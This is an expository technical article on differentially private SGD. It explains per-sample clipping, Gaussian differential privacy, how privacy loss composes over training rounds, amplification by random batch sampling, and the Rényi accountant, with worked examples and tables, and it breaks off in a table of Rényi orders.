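# Privacy composition and the averaging of noisy gradients across training rounds in differentially private SGD

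## What does one round of DP-SGD release?

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing results computed from personal data. It limits how much any one record can change the probability of each possible output, and algorithms usually meet this limit by adding random noise. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) applies the standard to machine learning. People use it to train neural networks on medical records, private messages or other data that the finished model should not reveal. In *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, Ertan and van Dijk (2026) call it the dominant paradigm for private training.

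Training takes many rounds, often thousands, and DP-SGD adds fresh noise with mean zero in each. Someone who collects many noisy measurements of the same quantity can therefore average them to reduce the noise and estimate the quantity more accurately. The privacy guarantee weakens with each round for the same reason. Both effects depend on what a single round releases.

### The steps of a round

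A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A loss function measures how badly the network does on a training record. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. Gradient descent repeatedly moves all the parameters a small step against the gradient. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset at every step would be slow, so stochastic gradient descent uses a small random batch of records instead. Each record in the batch affects the step, so the step can reveal information about that record.

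Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate introduced a private form of gradient descent in 2013. The algorithm in general use today follows Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, who also found a much tighter way to total the privacy loss over a training run. One round goes like this:

1. Draw a batch, in which each record lands with probability q.
2. Compute the gradient g of each record in the batch separately.
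3. Clip each gradient to length C, replacing g by g / max(1, ‖g‖/C). A gradient longer than C shrinks to length C and keeps its direction; a shorter one stays as it is.
4. Sum the clipped gradients, and add to every coordinate of the sum an independent Gaussian draw with mean 0 and standard deviation σC.
5. Divide by the intended batch size L, and move the parameters against the result by a step whose size the learning rate η sets.

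For example, suppose a model has two parameters, C = 1, σ = 1, and a batch of three records has gradients (3, 4), (0.3, −0.4) and (−0.6, 0). The first gradient has length 5, so clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). The other two are shorter than 1, so they stay the same. The clipped gradients sum to (0.3, 0.4). If the noise is (−0.9, 1.1), the noisy sum is (−0.6, 1.5), which the trainer divides by three to get (−0.2, 0.5). The division doesn't affect privacy, because it scales the gradients and the noise equally and anyone who knows L can undo it.

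Ordinary deep learning clips gradients for stability, and clipping after averaging is usually enough. DP-SGD has to clip each record's gradient before averaging. If it clipped only the average, one record with an enormous gradient could change the result by up to 2C. Clipping each gradient first limits the change from adding one record to at most C/L.

### Neighbouring datasets and the (ε, δ) guarantee

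Two datasets are neighbours if one contains exactly one record more than the other. The sensitivity of a computation is the largest possible distance between its results on neighbouring datasets. A sum of raw gradients generally has unbounded sensitivity, because a gradient can be arbitrarily long. The sum of clipped gradients has sensitivity C when the model at the start of the round is held fixed.

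A randomised algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outcomes,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Small ε means that the two datasets produce each outcome with nearly the same probability. The δ allows for outcomes that break the e^ε limit. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a guide for practitioners, explains how small δ should be by using a worst case, an algorithm that fully reveals each record with probability δ. With n records, an attacker then expects δn successes, so δ should be far below 1/n. Gaussian noise exceeds the limit gradually, by a little more as outcomes get rarer, rather than failing catastrophically like this.

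Whatever someone concludes or does after seeing the output, they would have been almost as likely to do so without your record in the data, regardless of what else they know. This does not keep your secrets safe in general. A model trained on hospital data may learn that a certain symptom goes with a certain disease, and someone who knows your symptom can apply this to you whether or not your record was included. The guarantee also does not make identification impossible. NIST, the US standards institute, gives a software vendor's promise that it does as an example of the claims its guidelines on differential privacy should help people assess. The strength of the protection depends on the privacy parameters. *How to DP-fy ML* reports that practitioners usually settle for ε up to 10 in deep learning, and at ε = 10 the factor e^ε is about 22,000.

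### One round as a test between two bell curves

For Gaussian noise, the loss can be measured more directly by considering an attacker who wants to know whether one particular record was in the batch, and who already knows the model, the training procedure and all the other records. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) uses this "strong adversary" to interpret privacy guarantees. Abadi and colleagues allow for a stronger attacker, who controls some or all of the other records.

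The attacker subtracts the other records' clipped gradients from the noisy sum, which leaves the noise, plus the target's clipped gradient if the target was present. In a model with a million parameters, the noise vector is about a thousand times σC in length, but nearly all of it is perpendicular to the target's gradient. The attacker knows the direction of that gradient and measures only along it, where the noise has standard deviation σC. In the worst case, the target's clipped gradient has the maximum length C, so the measurement follows N(0, σ²C²) if the target was absent and N(C, σ²C²) if it was present. After dividing by σC, the attacker has to distinguish N(0, 1) from N(1/σ, 1).

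Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, turned this test into a definition. An algorithm satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if telling its outputs on two neighbouring datasets apart is at least as hard as telling N(0, 1) from N(μ, 1) with a single draw. One round of DP-SGD thus has

μ = 1/σ,

which is also the signal-to-noise ratio: the target's largest possible contribution, C, over the noise that hides it, σC. The clipping norm has dropped out. This is the figure for a record that takes part in the round; an attacker who does not know whether the target was drawn into the batch has a harder task.

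If the record is equally likely beforehand to be present or absent, the best rule is to guess "present" when the measurement is above the midpoint μ/2. This guess is right with probability Φ(μ/2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. In the toy round, an attacker testing for the first record subtracts the contributions of the other two, which sum to (−0.3, −0.4), and gets (−0.3, 1.9). The measurement along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is then 1.34, which is above the midpoint of 0.5, so the attacker correctly guesses "present". The evidence is weak, because 1.34 is only 2.3 times as likely under N(1, 1) as under N(0, 1). It raises the probability that the record is present from 50 to 70 per cent.

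The same ratio leads back to ε and δ. A measurement z is e^(μz − μ²/2) times as likely with the record as without it. This factor has no ceiling as z grows, which is why Gaussian noise can never give a guarantee with δ = 0. It passes e^ε once z exceeds ε/μ + μ/2. Measurements beyond that point have probability Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) if the record is present and Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2) if it is absent. The δ has to cover whatever the first probability has in excess of e^ε times the second:

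δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

Dong and colleagues show that the conversion is exact, so μ determines the whole curve of valid (ε, δ) pairs and can be recovered from it. They credit an earlier appearance of the formula to Balle and Wang, whose *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2018) addressed how much noise a given (ε, δ) requires. At ε = 0 the formula reduces to 2Φ(μ/2) − 1. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (2024) uses this value to set the noise for a chosen level of attacker advantage, which is the rate of correct alarms minus the rate of false ones.

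The table compares the measures. The last two columns come from Kulynych and Honkela. The final column shows how many times more likely an attacker is to raise an alarm for a record that was present than for one that was not, when the attacker tolerates a false alarm rate of only one in a thousand.

| μ | σ for one round | Best accuracy, even odds | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | True alarms per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
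| 0.1 | 10 | 52% | 0.34 | 1.4 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 55% | 0.93 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 60% | 2 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 4.4 | 18 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 77% | 7.1 | 56 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 84% | 10 | 138 |

What counts as an acceptable μ is a matter of judgement. Dong and colleagues call 0.5 reasonably private, 1 borderline and 3 basically non-private, since at 3 an attacker can keep both kinds of error down to 7 per cent. Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, think μ = 1 still hides the difference reasonably well. The last column supports the stricter reading. At μ = 1 an attacker's overall accuracy is only 69 per cent, but one who claims a record was present only when very sure will catch about 2 per cent of the records that were present. If each record was equally likely to be present or absent, about 95 per cent of those claims will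 be right.

A single (ε, δ) pair describes all this badly. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) took the settings of a published image classifier and calculated what share of training records an attacker could detect at a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. The full analysis gives at most 61 per cent, while the ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ alone guarantees only that the share is at most 99.95 per cent. Values of ε computed at different δ also cannot be ranked. In one case from the paper, ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private in every respect than ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. A third measure, ρ, comes from zero-concentrated differential privacy, which bounds a family of distances between the two output distributions. For one Gaussian round, ρ is μ²/2 = 1/(2σ²), and it is convenient because it adds up over rounds.

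### The replace-one convention

Everything so far compares a dataset with the same dataset plus one record. Other papers call two datasets neighbours when one record has been swapped for a different one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) gives the names often used for the two conventions, "unbounded" for add-or-remove, because the size of the dataset changes, and "bounded" for replace-one. A swap can replace a clipped gradient of norm C with its opposite, which moves the sum by 2C. The sensitivity therefore doubles, and so does μ if the noise keeps the same standard deviation. When that standard deviation is C, one round has μ = 1 under add-or-remove and μ = 2 under replace-one. At δ = 10⁻⁵, these correspond to ε = 4.4 and ε = 10.

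The add-or-remove figure bounds how much an attacker can learn about whether a record was in the training data. If the attacker already knows that it was, the replace-one figure bounds how much they can learn about its contents, for instance which diagnosis a known patient received. Most software libraries report the add-or-remove figure. In *Beyond Membership*, Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025) built attacks that try to tell which of two versions of a record a model was trained on. The leakage they measured could exceed the reported add-or-remove guarantee, but it stayed within the replace-one guarantee.

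Published values of σ also need to be read with their convention in mind. Pillutla and colleagues define σ as the noise divided by the sensitivity and use replace-one by default, so their σ = 1 means noise of 2C. In a paper that follows Abadi and colleagues, it means noise of C. Zero-out, a convention between replace-one and add-or-remove, swaps a record for a blank whose gradient is always zero, which keeps the size of the dataset fixed. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (2024) notes that for DP-SGD with randomly drawn batches, the analysis under zero-out is the same as under add-or-remove.

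### Who sees the output, and who adds the noise

The usual analysis of DP-SGD assumes that the attacker sees the whole transcript, which is the noisy gradient from every round. An attacker who sees every intermediate model has the same information, because with plain gradient steps the noisy gradient is the difference between two successive models divided by the learning rate. Many attackers see much less, such as only the final model or only its predictions. The guarantee for the transcript also covers these cases, because computation on a differentially private output cannot weaken its guarantee unless it uses the data again. However, the guarantee may well overstate the privacy loss in these cases.

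In federated learning, the data stay on users' phones or in separate hospitals, but the intermediate models are shared with the participants. A server sends out the current model, each participant computes an update on their own data, and the server combines the updates into the next model. If the server adds noise only after combining the updates, the noise protects users against everyone who receives the new model except the server, which has already received each user's update without noise.

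The effect of the noise depends on who adds it as well as how much is added. In central differential privacy, a trusted party holds the raw data or raw updates and adds noise once, to the sum. In local differential privacy, users trust nobody, so each adds the full amount of noise before sending anything. The standard deviation of summed independent noise grows with the square root of the number of contributions. If 10,000 users each add noise of σC in a round, the sum therefore has noise of 100σC, compared with σC in the central case. This is why local methods usually lose so much accuracy. In distributed differential privacy, each user adds a smaller share, here σC/100, and the shares add up to noise of σC in the sum. This works only if cryptography or protected hardware prevents the server from seeing anything except the total. If the server could read a single update, the noise in that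 update would be a hundred times too small, giving μ = 100/σ.

### Whose privacy: records or users

A guarantee for one record covers one person only if each person contributes one record. Someone whose phone supplies hundreds of messages gets far less protection than a record-level ε suggests, especially when the messages are similar. Dong and colleagues prove that an algorithm with a given μ for one record has kμ for a group of k records. If one person contributes twenty records, a very strong μ = 0.1 becomes μ = 2, and ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ rises from 0.34 to 10. The general rule for (ε, δ) gives an even weaker group guarantee. *How to DP-fy ML* gives an example with a cap of twenty records per user, where a record-level guarantee of ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻²⁴ becomes a user-level guarantee of ε = 40 at δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶.

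The better remedy is user-level DP-SGD, in which the trainer combines all of a user's gradients in the round into one vector and then clips that vector to C. Adding or removing all of a user's data then changes the sum by at most C, so the one-round calculation is the same as before, with "user" in place of "record". Deployed systems sometimes protect devices instead of users. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (2024), for example, reports per-device guarantees for models trained by federated learning. Per-device protection is the same as user-level protection for someone with one phone, stronger for a family sharing a tablet, and weaker for a person whose phone and tablet both take part.

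## Why does each further round weaken the guarantee?

Releases that each reveal almost nothing can reveal a good deal together. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, describes an employer who pays for health insurance and regularly learns how many employees are having cancer treatment. No single count identifies anyone, but if the count rises on the day you are hired, your employer can guess that you are having treatment. Composition is the rule for combining the privacy losses of such releases into one total. Training depends heavily on this rule because a run may make thousands of releases about the same record.

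When a record participates in every round of a run with noise multiplier σ = 10, each round on its own is very private, with μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.34 at δ = 10⁻⁵, but the total privacy loss grows with each round.

### The privacy loss of one round

In the worst case, as before, the attacker's scaled measurement z follows N(μ, 1) if the record was present and N(0, 1) if it was absent, with μ = 1/σ. The privacy loss L is the logarithm of how many times as likely the measurement is with the record as without it:

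L = ln( P(z | present) / P(z | absent) ) = μz − μ²/2.

A positive L is evidence that the record was present, and a negative L is evidence that it was absent. L varies because z does, and since it is a straight-line function of a Gaussian measurement, it is Gaussian too. If the record was present, z has mean μ and variance 1, so L has mean μ · μ − μ²/2 = μ²/2 and variance μ²:

L ~ N(μ²/2, μ²).

If the record was absent, the mean loss is −μ²/2 and the variance is still μ². The two means are μ² apart and the standard deviation is μ, so the gap is again μ standard deviations. *Infinitely divisible privacy and beyond I* (2025) defines the Gaussian guarantee by this pair of loss distributions rather than by N(0, 1) and N(μ, 1). The mean loss when the record was present, μ²/2, is also the ρ of zero-concentrated differential privacy.

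An attacker needs to look only at L because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test at any false-alarm rate is to raise the alarm when L passes some threshold. The distribution of L therefore determines how well any attacker can do.

For σ = 10, the privacy loss from one round has mean 0.005 and standard deviation 0.1. One round is nearly all noise, and 48 per cent of the time the evidence suggests that a record was absent when it was present.

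### Adding up the rounds

The trainer draws fresh noise in every round. If the rounds are independent, the probability of a whole series of measurements is the product of their separate probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The losses of T rounds therefore add, and so do their means and variances. The total loss follows

N(Tμ²/2, Tμ²).

This is the distribution for a single round with μ√T in place of μ. The total is thus

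μ√T = √T/σ,

and ρ adds up to T/(2σ²). If the rounds have different values of μ, the total is the square root of the sum of their squares, as Dong and colleagues show. The result is exact rather than an upper limit, because an attacker achieves it whenever the record's clipped gradient has length C in every round.

Each round moves the expected evidence 0.005 in the right direction. The noise moves it by about 0.1 in either direction, but these movements partly cancel. After 100 rounds the evidence has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, and it points the wrong way only 31 per cent of the time. *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to diffusion sampling, in which a model generates data through many noisy steps.

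### Composition as averaging

Averaging leads to the same total by a shorter route. Suppose that the target's clipped gradient is the same vector of length C in every round. After subtracting the other records' gradients, the attacker has T measurements along its direction, each equal to C plus noise of standard deviation σC. The mean of these measurements is C plus noise of standard deviation σC/√T. Its signal-to-noise ratio is

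C / (σC/√T) = √T/σ,

which is the composed μ. With σ = 10, the mean of 100 rounds has noise C, exactly as if the trainer had released the gradient once with σ = 1.

Composition, which adds up the privacy loss across rounds, and averaging, which reduces the noise, must give the same guarantee. The total loss is μ(z₁ + … + z_T) − Tμ²/2, which depends on the measurements only through their sum, so an attacker who keeps only the mean loses nothing. From the mean, the attacker can generate T measurements with exactly the same distribution as the originals, without further access to the private data. They draw T values of fresh noise with standard deviation σC, subtract the average of those values from each, and add the mean. T releases with noise σC therefore give an attacker exactly as much information as one release with noise σC/√T.

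In real training the model changes, so the target's gradient points in a different direction each round, and a plain average of the noisy gradients would weaken the signal. The attacker can instead measure each round's noisy gradient along the direction of the target's gradient in that round, then average the measurements. This works just as well as a plain average would if the direction stayed fixed. All T noisy gradients can be joined end to end into one long vector. The target contributes a vector of length √(C² + … + C²) = C√T, and the noise has standard deviation σC in every direction, because independent Gaussian noise of equal size is rotationally symmetric. The whole run is therefore equivalent to a single round with a signal of C√T. Dong and colleagues derive the composition formula from this symmetry. *Shifted Interpolation for Differential Privacy* (2024) states as a lemma that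 a shift spread over many coordinates is as easy to detect as a shift of the same total length along one coordinate.

### When rounds depend on earlier rounds

Each round of DP-SGD depends on the rounds before it, because it computes its gradients on a model already updated with their noisy gradients. If the target record was used in the first round, it influences every other record's gradient in later rounds, which seems to give the attacker more traces to look for.

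These traces give the attacker no new information, because the attacker has already seen the first round's output. The probability of two outputs y₁ and y₂ is P(y₁) · P(y₂ | y₁). Given y₁, the second round starts from the same known model whether or not the target was present. The other records' gradients are therefore also the same, and the attacker can subtract them as before. Only the target's own clipped gradient affects the second output differently, and fresh noise hides it. The second round therefore has μ of at most 1/σ, whatever y₁ was. The first factor, P(y₁), already accounts for any influence that passed through y₁.

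Dong and colleagues prove this for differential privacy generally, provided each round meets its guarantee for every possible history of earlier outputs. Pillutla and colleagues prove that, with Gaussian noise, a run with this kind of feedback has the same guarantee as a run whose sequence of models is fixed in advance. They warn that this equivalence does not hold for every kind of noise.

The argument works only if the trainer adds the noise before reusing the result. Van Dijk and Nguyen (2023) explain in *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* that this is why DP-SGD computes all the gradients in a batch using the same model. If it instead updated the model after each record, as ordinary stochastic gradient descent can, and added noise only at the end of the batch, one record could alter the clipped gradients of all the records after it, and the sum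 could change by much more than C.

### From μ to ε

The composed guarantee has the same form as a single round's, so the one-round formulas also convert it to ε and to the attacker's accuracy. The table shows the results for σ = 10. The standard deviation of the total loss equals μ.

| Rounds T | μ | Mean loss | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Best accuracy, even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.34 | 52% |
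| 10 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 1.2 | 56% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 5 | 18 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 50 | 92 | nearly 100% |

Even when each round is very private, the combined guarantee is borderline after 100 rounds and almost gone after 1,000. After 10,000 rounds, the best attacker guesses wrong about three times in ten million.

Ten times as many rounds multiply μ by √10, or about 3.2, throughout the table, but they multiply ε by 3.5 at the top and by 5.1 at the bottom. ε has to exceed nearly all the losses that could occur, so in this table it lies between 3.4 and 4.2 standard deviations above the mean loss. With few rounds the mean is negligible, and ε roughly follows the standard deviation, which grows in proportion to √T. But the mean grows in proportion to T. It overtakes the standard deviation at 400 rounds, and from about 7,000 rounds it makes up more than half of ε.

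Both kinds of growth are visible in a simple upper limit that Steinke gives for zero-concentrated differential privacy:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), with ρ = T/(2σ²).

The first term grows like T and the second like √T. The formula somewhat overestimates ε, giving 5.3 instead of 4.4 at 100 rounds and 98 instead of 92 at 10,000. Smith (2025) writes in the lecture notes *Advanced Composition* that ε increases only with the square root of the number of stages, which describes the top of the table fairly well but not the bottom.

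### What the older rules lose

Older composition rules use each round's ε and δ instead of the full distribution of its privacy loss, and they give much looser bounds on the total privacy loss for the same 100 rounds.

Basic composition dates from the first papers on differential privacy, in 2006, and adds the ε values and the δ values of all the rounds. When δ = 0, this follows because each round changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, so the product of T such probabilities changes by at most a factor of e^(Tε). One hundred rounds, each with ε = 0.34 and δ = 10⁻⁵, give a total of ε = 34 and δ = 10⁻³.

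This rule overestimates the total privacy loss because it adds up worst cases. A single round's loss exceeds 0.34 only about once in 2,500 rounds, and the total would reach 34 only if the rounds averaged 0.34. The total has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, so 34 is more than 33 standard deviations above the mean. Even this ε of 34 comes with a δ a hundred times too large. Bringing the total δ back to 10⁻⁵ would require δ = 10⁻⁷ in each round, which raises each round's ε to 0.45 and the sum to 45, about ten times the exact figure.

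If δ must be zero, though, no rule can improve on adding the ε values in general. Steinke shows this with Laplace noise, which can give a guarantee with δ = 0. When a record shifts T such releases in the same direction, some outputs are e^(Tε) times as likely with the record as without it. These outputs occur only if all T noise values are positive, which has probability 2^(−T). A small δ lets the analysis ignore such outcomes.

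Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan (2010), in *Boosting and differential privacy*, took advantage of this. Their paper was mainly about boosting, a method for making learning algorithms more accurate, but it also contained what people now call the advanced composition theorem. The theorem treats the total loss as a random sum, in which high and low values partly cancel. For an extra allowance δ′, which the user chooses, the total δ is Tδ + δ′ and the total ε is

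Tε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2T ln(1/δ′)).

With δ′ = 10⁻⁵, the first term is 13.8 and the second is 16.3, so the total ε is about 30. This is barely better than addition because the first term grows roughly with ε², and the per-round ε of 0.34 is large. For only ten rounds, the formula gives 6.5, which is worse than the 3.4 from addition. It does far better when the individual ε values are small and there are many rounds. In that case, the noise in each release has to grow only like √T to keep the total guarantee fixed as T grows, whereas basic composition requires it to grow like T.

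Advanced composition gives a loose bound because it uses only ε and δ for each round, and these don't determine how the privacy loss is distributed. With an ε of 0.34, the loss could always be either −0.34 or +0.34, and the theorem has to cover that case. The standard deviation would then be nearly 0.34, while the actual one is 0.1. The first term of the bound also allows for a mean loss of 0.138 per round, while the actual mean is 0.005.

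*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) shows how much of this gap better mathematics can close. It treats privacy as a trade-off between the attacker's false alarms and missed detections, and from this derives the best possible rule for rounds of which only ε and δ are known. Its simplified formula gives about 22 in the example, and the optimal rule gives about 19. No rule that uses only ε and δ can guarantee a smaller loss, because the paper constructs mechanisms with the same ε and δ that lose exactly as much privacy as the optimal rule allows, although the Gaussian mechanism loses less.

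Working with (ε, δ) pairs is also computationally hard. In *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015), Murtagh and Vadhan showed that finding the best total ε is #P-hard when ε and δ differ between rounds, so a fast exact method would imply P = NP. For Gaussian rounds, it is enough to add the squares of the μ values.

Dong and colleagues avoided the loss by keeping the attacker's whole trade-off curve through every round and converting to ε only at the end. They attribute the loss in the older approach to "premature summarization", a phrase from the statistician Susan Holmes. The table lists all the totals for 100 rounds at σ = 10.

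| Rule | Total ε | Total δ |
|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | 34 | 10⁻³ |
| Advanced composition | 30 | 10⁻³ |
| Kairouz and colleagues, simplified | 22 | 10⁻³ |
| Kairouz and colleagues, optimal | 19 | 10⁻³ |
| Exact Gaussian composition | 3.1 | 10⁻³ |
| Exact Gaussian composition | 4.4 | 10⁻⁵ |

Changing the kind of noise would not stop privacy loss from accumulating. Dong and colleagues prove a central limit theorem for privacy, in which many releases that are each very private combine to give approximately a Gaussian guarantee, whatever noise they use. The approximation can be good after only ten releases. If each has ε = 0.32 and δ = 0, their combined trade-off curve is within 0.013 of the curve for μ = 1.

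### Counting participations

The T in √T/σ counts only the rounds in which the record participates. In any other round it contributes nothing, so once the attacker knows the earlier outputs, the new output has the same distribution with the record as without it. The loss in that round is exactly zero. This is true even if the record helped to shape the model from which the round starts, because the earlier outputs have already revealed that influence. A record that participates in k rounds therefore has

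μ = √k/σ,

however long the run is. The formula assumes that the attacker knows which rounds these are; batches drawn at random need a different calculation.

Suppose a trainer divides 10,000 records into 100 fixed batches and goes through all the batches 100 times, and that adding or removing a record leaves the others in the same batches. Each record then participates in only 100 of the 10,000 rounds. With σ = 10, the total is μ = 1 and ε = 4.4, compared with ε = 92 for a record that participates in every round. If the trainer goes through the data only once, each record participates once, and ε stays at 0.34 even though the run has 100 rounds. If some records participate more often than others, the guarantee for the whole dataset has to cover the one that participates most.

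Pillutla and colleagues get the same square root by stacking the gradients of all rounds and bounding how far one record can move the stack. Adding or removing a record moves it by at most C√k, and replacing one moves it by at most twice that.

A round reveals less about a record when the record's gradient is short. If a record's clipped gradient has length C/2 every time it is used, μ is half its usual value for an attacker testing for that record. The formal guarantee can't use this smaller μ, because it has to hold for every possible record, including one whose gradient always reaches length C.

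Repeated participation also weakens the guarantee less than having several records in the same round. Twenty records in one round multiply μ by 20, as in the group guarantee, because a single draw of noise hides them all, whereas one record in twenty rounds multiplies μ by only √20, or about 4.5, because each round adds separate noise. The schedule therefore matters for someone who contributes twenty records. At σ = 10, if each record participates in five rounds and all twenty share the same five, the person's total μ is 4.5. If the trainer spreads these 100 participations over 100 different rounds, the total is 1.

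## How is the total computed when batches are drawn at random?

The total √k/σ for a record that participates in k rounds assumes that the attacker knows which rounds those are. In DP-SGD, the trainer normally keeps them secret. In each round, the trainer includes each record in the batch independently with probability q, which is called Poisson sampling. The protection added by this secret random sampling is called amplification by sampling.

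Drawing batches at random and keeping them secret greatly reduces ε. In a run of 10,000 rounds with q = 0.01 and σ = 1, a record participates about 100 times. If it participated in all 10,000 rounds, μ would be 100 and ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ would be about 5,400. If it participated in 100 rounds that the attacker knew, μ would be 10 and ε would be 92. When the rounds are kept secret, μ is about 1.3 and ε is about 6.

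### One sampled round

Set C = 1 and let z be the attacker's measurement along the direction of the target's gradient. If the target is not in the dataset, z follows N(0, σ²). If it is in the dataset, it probably sat this round out, so z follows a mixture:

(1 − q) · N(0, σ²) + q · N(1, σ²).

The measurement is therefore

1 − q + q · e^((z − 1/2)/σ²)

times as likely with the record as without it. In the toy round with σ = 1, a measurement of 1.34 was 2.3 times as likely if the record was present. With q = 0.01, the same measurement is only 0.99 + 0.01 × 2.3 = 1.013 times as likely. The attacker sees a slightly high number, but noise explains it nearly as well as a record that had a 1 per cent chance of being used.

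The factor also has a lower limit but no upper limit. It can never fall below 1 − q, because a low measurement reveals little about a record that was probably left out of the batch anyway, while a measurement of 5 still makes the record's presence in the dataset 1.9 times as likely. Swapping the two datasets swaps the two tails, so the guarantees for adding and removing a record need separate calculations, and the reported ε has to cover the worse of the two.

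### The limit formula

Random sampling makes the privacy loss from each round non-Gaussian, so the exact rule of adding squared μ values does not apply. Over many rounds, though, the total loss becomes nearly Gaussian.

Write the factor above as 1 + x, with x = q(e^((z − 1/2)/σ²) − 1). When the record is absent, x has mean 0 and variance q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1). For small x, ln(1 + x) is close to x − x²/2. The loss in one round therefore has a variance of about q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1) and a mean of about minus half of that. Over T rounds both add up, and by the central limit theorem the total approaches N(−μ²/2, μ²), with

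μ ≈ q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

This is exactly the loss distribution of a Gaussian guarantee when the record is absent. Bu, Dong and colleagues proved the limit in *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) when T grows and q√T approaches a constant. In the example, q√T is 1 and e − 1 is 1.72, so μ ≈ √1.72 ≈ 1.31, which converts to ε ≈ 6.0 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

Averaging gives nearly the same answer when the noise is large. An attacker who doesn't know which rounds included the record can average the measurements from all T rounds. The record contributes C in only a fraction q of them, so the average has a signal of qC and noise with standard deviation σC/√T, a ratio of q√T/σ. An attacker who knew which rounds included the record would average only those and get a ratio of √(qT)/σ. Hiding which rounds included the record therefore multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by √q, or 0.1 when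 q = 0.01.

For large σ, the limit formula reduces to this same q√T/σ, because e^(1/σ²) − 1 is then close to 1/σ². At σ = 1, the plain average gives a ratio of 1.0, while the best attacker gets 1.31 by giving extra weight to the highest measurements, where the record is most likely to have participated.

### Why the protection collapses when σ is small

Giving extra weight to high measurements helps more as the noise shrinks. The table varies only σ, with q = 0.01 and T = 10,000 fixed.

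| σ | μ from the limit formula | μ if the attacker knows the 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 2.6 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 7.3 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 23 | 25 |
| 0.3 | 259 | 33 |

Halving σ from 4 to 2 roughly doubles μ, but halving it from 1 to 0.5 multiplies μ by 5.6. By σ = 0.4 the tenfold advantage has almost disappeared. The values in the last row are impossible, since an attacker who knows the rounds cannot do worse than one who doesn't. The approximation fails there because a single round can carry so much evidence that the total over 10,000 rounds is not close to Gaussian.

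Sampling hides a record only if the noise hides whether the record participated. In a round where it did, a typical measurement is z = 1, and the factor for that round is about 1 + q·e^(1/(2σ²)). For q = 0.01, this factor is less than 1.02 at σ = 1 and reaches 2 at σ = 0.33, where e^(1/(2σ²)) equals 1/q. At that noise level or below, the attacker can usually identify the rounds in which the record participated.

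The standard sampling rule for (ε, δ) follows the same pattern. It changes a round's ε to ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) and its δ to qδ. A small ε shrinks roughly in proportion to q, so when q = 0.01, an ε of 0.34 becomes 0.004. A large ε falls by at most ln(1/q), which is 4.6 for the same q, so the ε of 10 for one round at σ = 0.5 becomes 5.4.

Bu and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, with q = 256/60,000. μ was 0.57 with σ = 1.1 and 60 epochs (passes through the data), and 4.78 with σ = 0.5 and 100 epochs. The extra epochs multiplied μ by only 1.3, while the lower noise multiplied it by 6.5. Test accuracy rose from 96.6 to 98.0 per cent.

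### Moments and Rényi accountants

The limit formula is an approximation, but a trainer who promises a certain ε needs an upper bound. Abadi and colleagues provided one with the moments accountant, which uses averages of powers of the likelihood ratio instead of the full loss distribution. The method later became part of Rényi differential privacy, which Mironov introduced in 2017. *LAP2* (Mohammady, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training with Laplace noise, describes the steps and later refinements.

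First, choose an order α above 1 and compute the average of the likelihood ratio raised to the power α, with the record absent. For whole-number α, multiplying out the power gives a finite sum:

A(α) = Σ C(α, k) · (1 − q)^(α−k) · q^k · e^((k² − k)/(2σ²)),

where k runs from 0 to α and C(α, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from α. The Rényi loss of one round is ln A(α)/(α − 1).

The second step is to multiply the logarithm for one round by T, the number of rounds. The average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages, so the logarithms of those averages add over rounds. As with Gaussian composition, they also add when later rounds depend on earlier outputs.

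Third, convert the total R(α) to ε at the chosen δ:

ε = R(α) + ln(1 − 1/α) − ln(δα)/(α − 1).

Finally, repeat this for many orders and keep the smallest ε. Each order gives a valid bound, so choosing the best one afterwards costs nothing. For q = 0.01, σ = 1 and T = 10,000, at δ = 10⁻⁵:

| Order α | Total Rényi loss R(α) | Added by conversion | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.72 | 10.13 | 11.8 |
| 3 | 2.65 | 4.80 | 7.4 |
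| 4 | 3.63 | 3.09 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 4.69 | 2.25 | 6.9 |

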